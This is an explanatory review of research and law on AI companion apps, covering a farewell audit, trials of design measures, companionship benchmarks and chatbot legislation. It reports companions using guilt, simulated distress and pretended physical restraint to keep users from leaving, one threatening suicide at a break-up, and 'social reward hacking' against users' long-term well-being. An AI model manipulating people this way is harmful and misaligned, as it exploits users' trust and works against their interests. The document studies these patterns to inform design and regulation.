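Goodbyes are a good place to look for this conflict, because the user wants to stop and the company may want them to continue. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and more often in long ones.

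The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

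The paper's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others it implied that it would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, it acted as though it could stop the user from leaving, for example by grabbing their wrist. Some replies combined several tactics.

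A friend at a party might also ask "You're leaving already?", so anyone who finds that harmless would need to lower the rates by up to a third. The audit also can't show what the companies intended. Users create the characters on Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous lover will be clingy. The audit found none of these replies from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, which sold no premium extras at the time. That is consistent with the idea that revenue drives these replies, but Flourish is only one app, and De Freitas owns shares in the company behind it.

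To test the tactics, 1,161 adults chatted with the researchers' own companion, Jessie, for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. When Jessie wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it had one more thing to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper also reports up to 14 times more engagement, which comes closest to the rise in messages, from 0.23 to 3.6 per person, while time rose about sixfold.

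An extra minute matters little to one person, but it adds up for a company with millions of users. People also don't seem to have enjoyed that minute. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, but enjoyment explained neither. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it, including one person who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

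The "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it works without an established bond. But nobody could stay more than ten extra minutes, and the researchers did not follow up with people afterwards, so these experiments don't show that such tactics make anyone lonelier or more dependent.

Companies might drop the tactics if customers punished them. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 46 after a neutral goodbye, and 43 after the "one more thing" message. That message, the tactic that held people longest, apparently lost the company no goodwill, so competition alone is unlikely to remove it.

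For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. It was based on a character with a mental illness, from a book she hadn't read. Another woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company profited from this, though her account doesn't show that it planned to.

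Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that exploit people's urge to build and maintain relationships to make them act in the product's interest instead of their own. They recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy without escalating it, and stop ending every message with a question. They have not tested these changes, but the first hardly needs testing because few adults would want a product that resists being switched off.

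### Socioaffective alignment

A company could avoid all these tactics and still build an agent that its users would be better off without. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain how. Engineers who try to align an AI with human goals usually treat those goals as fixed. They specify what people want, then ask people whether the AI delivers it. But in a long relationship, the AI can change both what its user wants and how the user judges the AI. Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI to human goals while allowing for the ways the AI and its user influence each other.

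A chatbot trained to have long conversations might lengthen them by being more interesting, or by gradually leading a user to prefer it to her sister. She would report being satisfied either way. Kirk and colleagues call the second route social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to score well on a short-term measure at the expense of its user's long-term well-being. They compare it to a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Social reward hacking is harder to spot than a scam because it can happen without anyone intending it.

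Designers must still make the difficult decisions of how to weigh what users enjoy now against what will help them later, how far an agent may influence someone who trusts it, and how to balance its company against human company. A company that claims to know its users' long-term interests could easily become paternalistic or self-serving. Kirk and colleagues don't offer a formula for these decisions. Their most practical suggestion is to help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would disapprove of on reflection. A monthly summary of when and for how long someone chatted would be a modest start.

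### Design measures and how well they work

Reminders that the agent is a machine are easy to add and popular with legislators. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who are sceptical of current policies, wrote a commentary urging researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026). They argue that reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They expect less harm in less emotional conversations (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). WUWM (2026) reports a further worry that reminders may encourage people to disclose intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

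These arguments lack direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from the short experiments in which people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. Reminding users that the companion is an AI might therefore take away some comfort while telling most of them nothing new. The reminder could be more useful to someone who has started to believe that the companion has needs.

Zhao and colleagues' study of a two-week break from AI assistants is the closest test of **breaks and time limits**. The gap in daily social interactions between the two groups widened as the break went on. Two weeks after it ended, people who had taken the long break also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (0.18 standard deviations each). But they had mostly used AI for work, and giving it up for two weeks is very different from seeing a pop-up.

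Sudden interruptions can also hurt users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. A limit that people set themselves, with a warning before it takes effect, should be gentler than an outage. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) considered making people wait for replies, but rejected long delays because they would merely obstruct people rather than encourage more thoughtful use. It adds that delays may suit products whose designers want people to stop.

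**Prompts to contact other people** have only indirect support. The Flourish app includes them, but it reduced students' loneliness only very slightly, and nobody compared it with a version without the prompts. A prompt to ring a friend may help a student who has been putting it off, but for a widower whose friends have died, it is a reminder of what he lacks.

**Less flattery** is better supported. In a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were slightly more satisfied with their social lives after using a neutral AI than after using a sycophantic one. Designers would lose little by reducing flattery, since a companion can be kind without agreeing that its user should end a friendship.

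**Limits on memory** look less promising. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, only some people had an AI that could draw on their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory 84 out of 100 when it had this ability and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI or on their emotional or social health, and it made them see the AI as only slightly more of a friend (3 points out of 100). Warmth had a much larger effect on seeing the AI as a friend (14 points), and warm versions without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones.

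Poor memory has drawbacks too. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a character kept forgetting things it had shared with one user, who kept reminding it. A company that limits memory to discourage attachment may just give attached users more work.

**Limits on claimed feelings** have been tested only in combination with other changes. The warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial claimed emotions, but they also differed from the cold ones in other ways. They increased attachment without improving health, and made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious (5 points out of 100). These results support reducing warmth overall, but a small reduction may not help. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so making the warmest ones slightly less gushing could make them more attractive. Coldness can also upset people. Of those who said goodbye to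 the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

De Freitas proposes a more selective approach. Designers would keep steady availability, validation and empathy, which can support a secure attachment, but remove guilt appeals and simulated distress, which make users feel responsible for the companion. The approach is attractive because it targets features that help the company more than the user. He predicts that such appeals will be more effective at keeping people using the companion when they are more attached to it. Researchers could test this by varying attachment and the appeals separately.

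**Giving users notice before a persona changes** is also easy to defend. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and left altogether. Nobody has randomly varied how much notice people get. In the experiment on imagined Replika updates, people expected to mourn less if they could switch back, so letting them keep the old version for a while may help more than a warning.

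Letting drivers choose the agent's mode would suit cars, because some drivers want only safety prompts and others want company. Cockram and colleagues propose this but did not test it. Their agent, Zoe, already worked in a similar way, giving safety prompts by default and offering games and facts as optional extras. A fair test would let half the drivers choose a mode and assign the others one at random, then compare alertness, distraction and how often people turned the agent off. The default mode matters as much as the range of options, because many drivers will never change it.

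All these measures treat every user alike. Nguyen and colleagues argue for a graduated response, in which an agent steps in only when signs of overreliance recur and build up. Open-source models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 behaviours the team examined in at least one set-up, though some behaviours were too rare to show whether detection would work for other users. The approach would avoid interrupting the many people who call a chatbot their friend only once. But it would also require software to monitor intimate conversations continuously, which some users would find worse than a pop-up.

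### Scoring how companionable a model is

Companies need to measure how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship in order to improve it, but ordinary AI tests measure whether answers are correct. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark of 368 messages that a user looking for companionship might send, based on 53 Reddit posts. Some thank the chatbot for being the only one who understands, while others mention grief or loneliness. A language model then rates each of the chatbot's replies for traits that reinforce companionship, such as flattery or claimed emotions, and traits that maintain boundaries, such as recommending human support.

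All four models tested in mid-2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries when users revealed a vulnerability such as anxiety.

Kaffee and colleagues find that last pattern worrying, since vulnerable people may need boundaries most. But these people may also need sympathy first. INTIMA scores one reply at a time, so it can't distinguish an agent that comforts someone one day and suggests a doctor the next from one that never mentions a doctor. The models tested are also old now.

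*CompanionBench* tests models in interactive conversations in Chinese and English, and it uses a different standard. It rewards substantive support, such as knowing when to challenge a user, and is meant to distinguish this from a show of warmth. Models built for role-play scored near the bottom. An agent that constantly recommends human contact might do well on INTIMA and poorly on a test of support. Researchers could make both benchmarks more useful by checking whether agents with better scores leave their users less lonely or less dependent.

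### What companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic allow emotional support but discourage dependence. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting users' real-world ties. Under this section, models should avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

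These are statements of intent, and a company can fail to meet them. Outsiders can test replies with a benchmark, but only the company can see whether heavy users withdraw from other people over the following months.

Companion apps sell a relationship. Replika's listing calls it "The AI companion who cares", and its chief executive has asked how anyone could fail to love something "that is always there for you, that never criticises you". Kirk and colleagues quote that remark as a sign that some developers may not prioritise the risks of flattery. Character.AI's strictest limit is based on age. It protects many of the users whom parents and courts worry about most, but it doesn't cover lonely young adults, such as a 19-year-old.

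### California's law

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That wording seems broad enough to include general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. The law exempts limited video-game characters, bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. An in-car agent that remembers its driver and chats about her day does not clearly fall under any of these exemptions.

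The law regulates companionship without forbidding it. Its main demands are these:

| Who it protects | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone whom the chatbot could mislead | Disclose that it is not human, if a reasonable person would think it was |
| All users | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| Users known to be minors | Disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexual content |

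From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The crisis protocol has the best justification, because people tell companions about suicidal thoughts, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions often responded badly. But counting referrals will not show whether they help, because the number could rise if more users are in crisis or if the software got better at detecting them.

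The disclosure rule may change little, since most adult users already know they are talking to an AI. As Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out, the law doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so cautious companies may disclose regardless.

The three-hour reminder will reach few people. The adults in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged well under an hour a day, and a teenager could talk to a companion for two hours every night without triggering it. The suggestion to take a break is probably harmless to those who see it, but no trial supports the choice of three hours.

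Legislators removed the provision that the farewell audit supports most directly. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The requirement was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it, with trade groups including TechNet opposed. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments also dropped the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters.

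A ban on "encouraging increased engagement" could have been too vague, since any enjoyable conversation encourages more use. A narrower rule that the companion must let users go when they say goodbye would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could check compliance at little cost, using the method De Freitas and colleagues used.

### New York, Washington and Beijing

*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, includes California's law in that wave. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires the broad reminders that California dropped. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours, and must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius's scepticism applies more strongly here, because the reminders also reach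 isolated adults who already know that the companion is software.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry sets no rules, but the FTC is asking the right questions, because outside researchers can observe a companion's manipulative reply when a user says goodbye but cannot see whether the company measured its effect on revenue and kept it.

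China's internet regulator proposed the most intrusive approach in draft measures published in December 2025. The draft covers AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. It would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and oblige providers to intervene when users show signs of dependence. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that software can detect many such signs, but they do not yet suggest that intervening helps. The draft would also bar providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. This requirement has the strongest evidence, because the farewell experiments show that obstruction keeps people talking after they have decided to stop.
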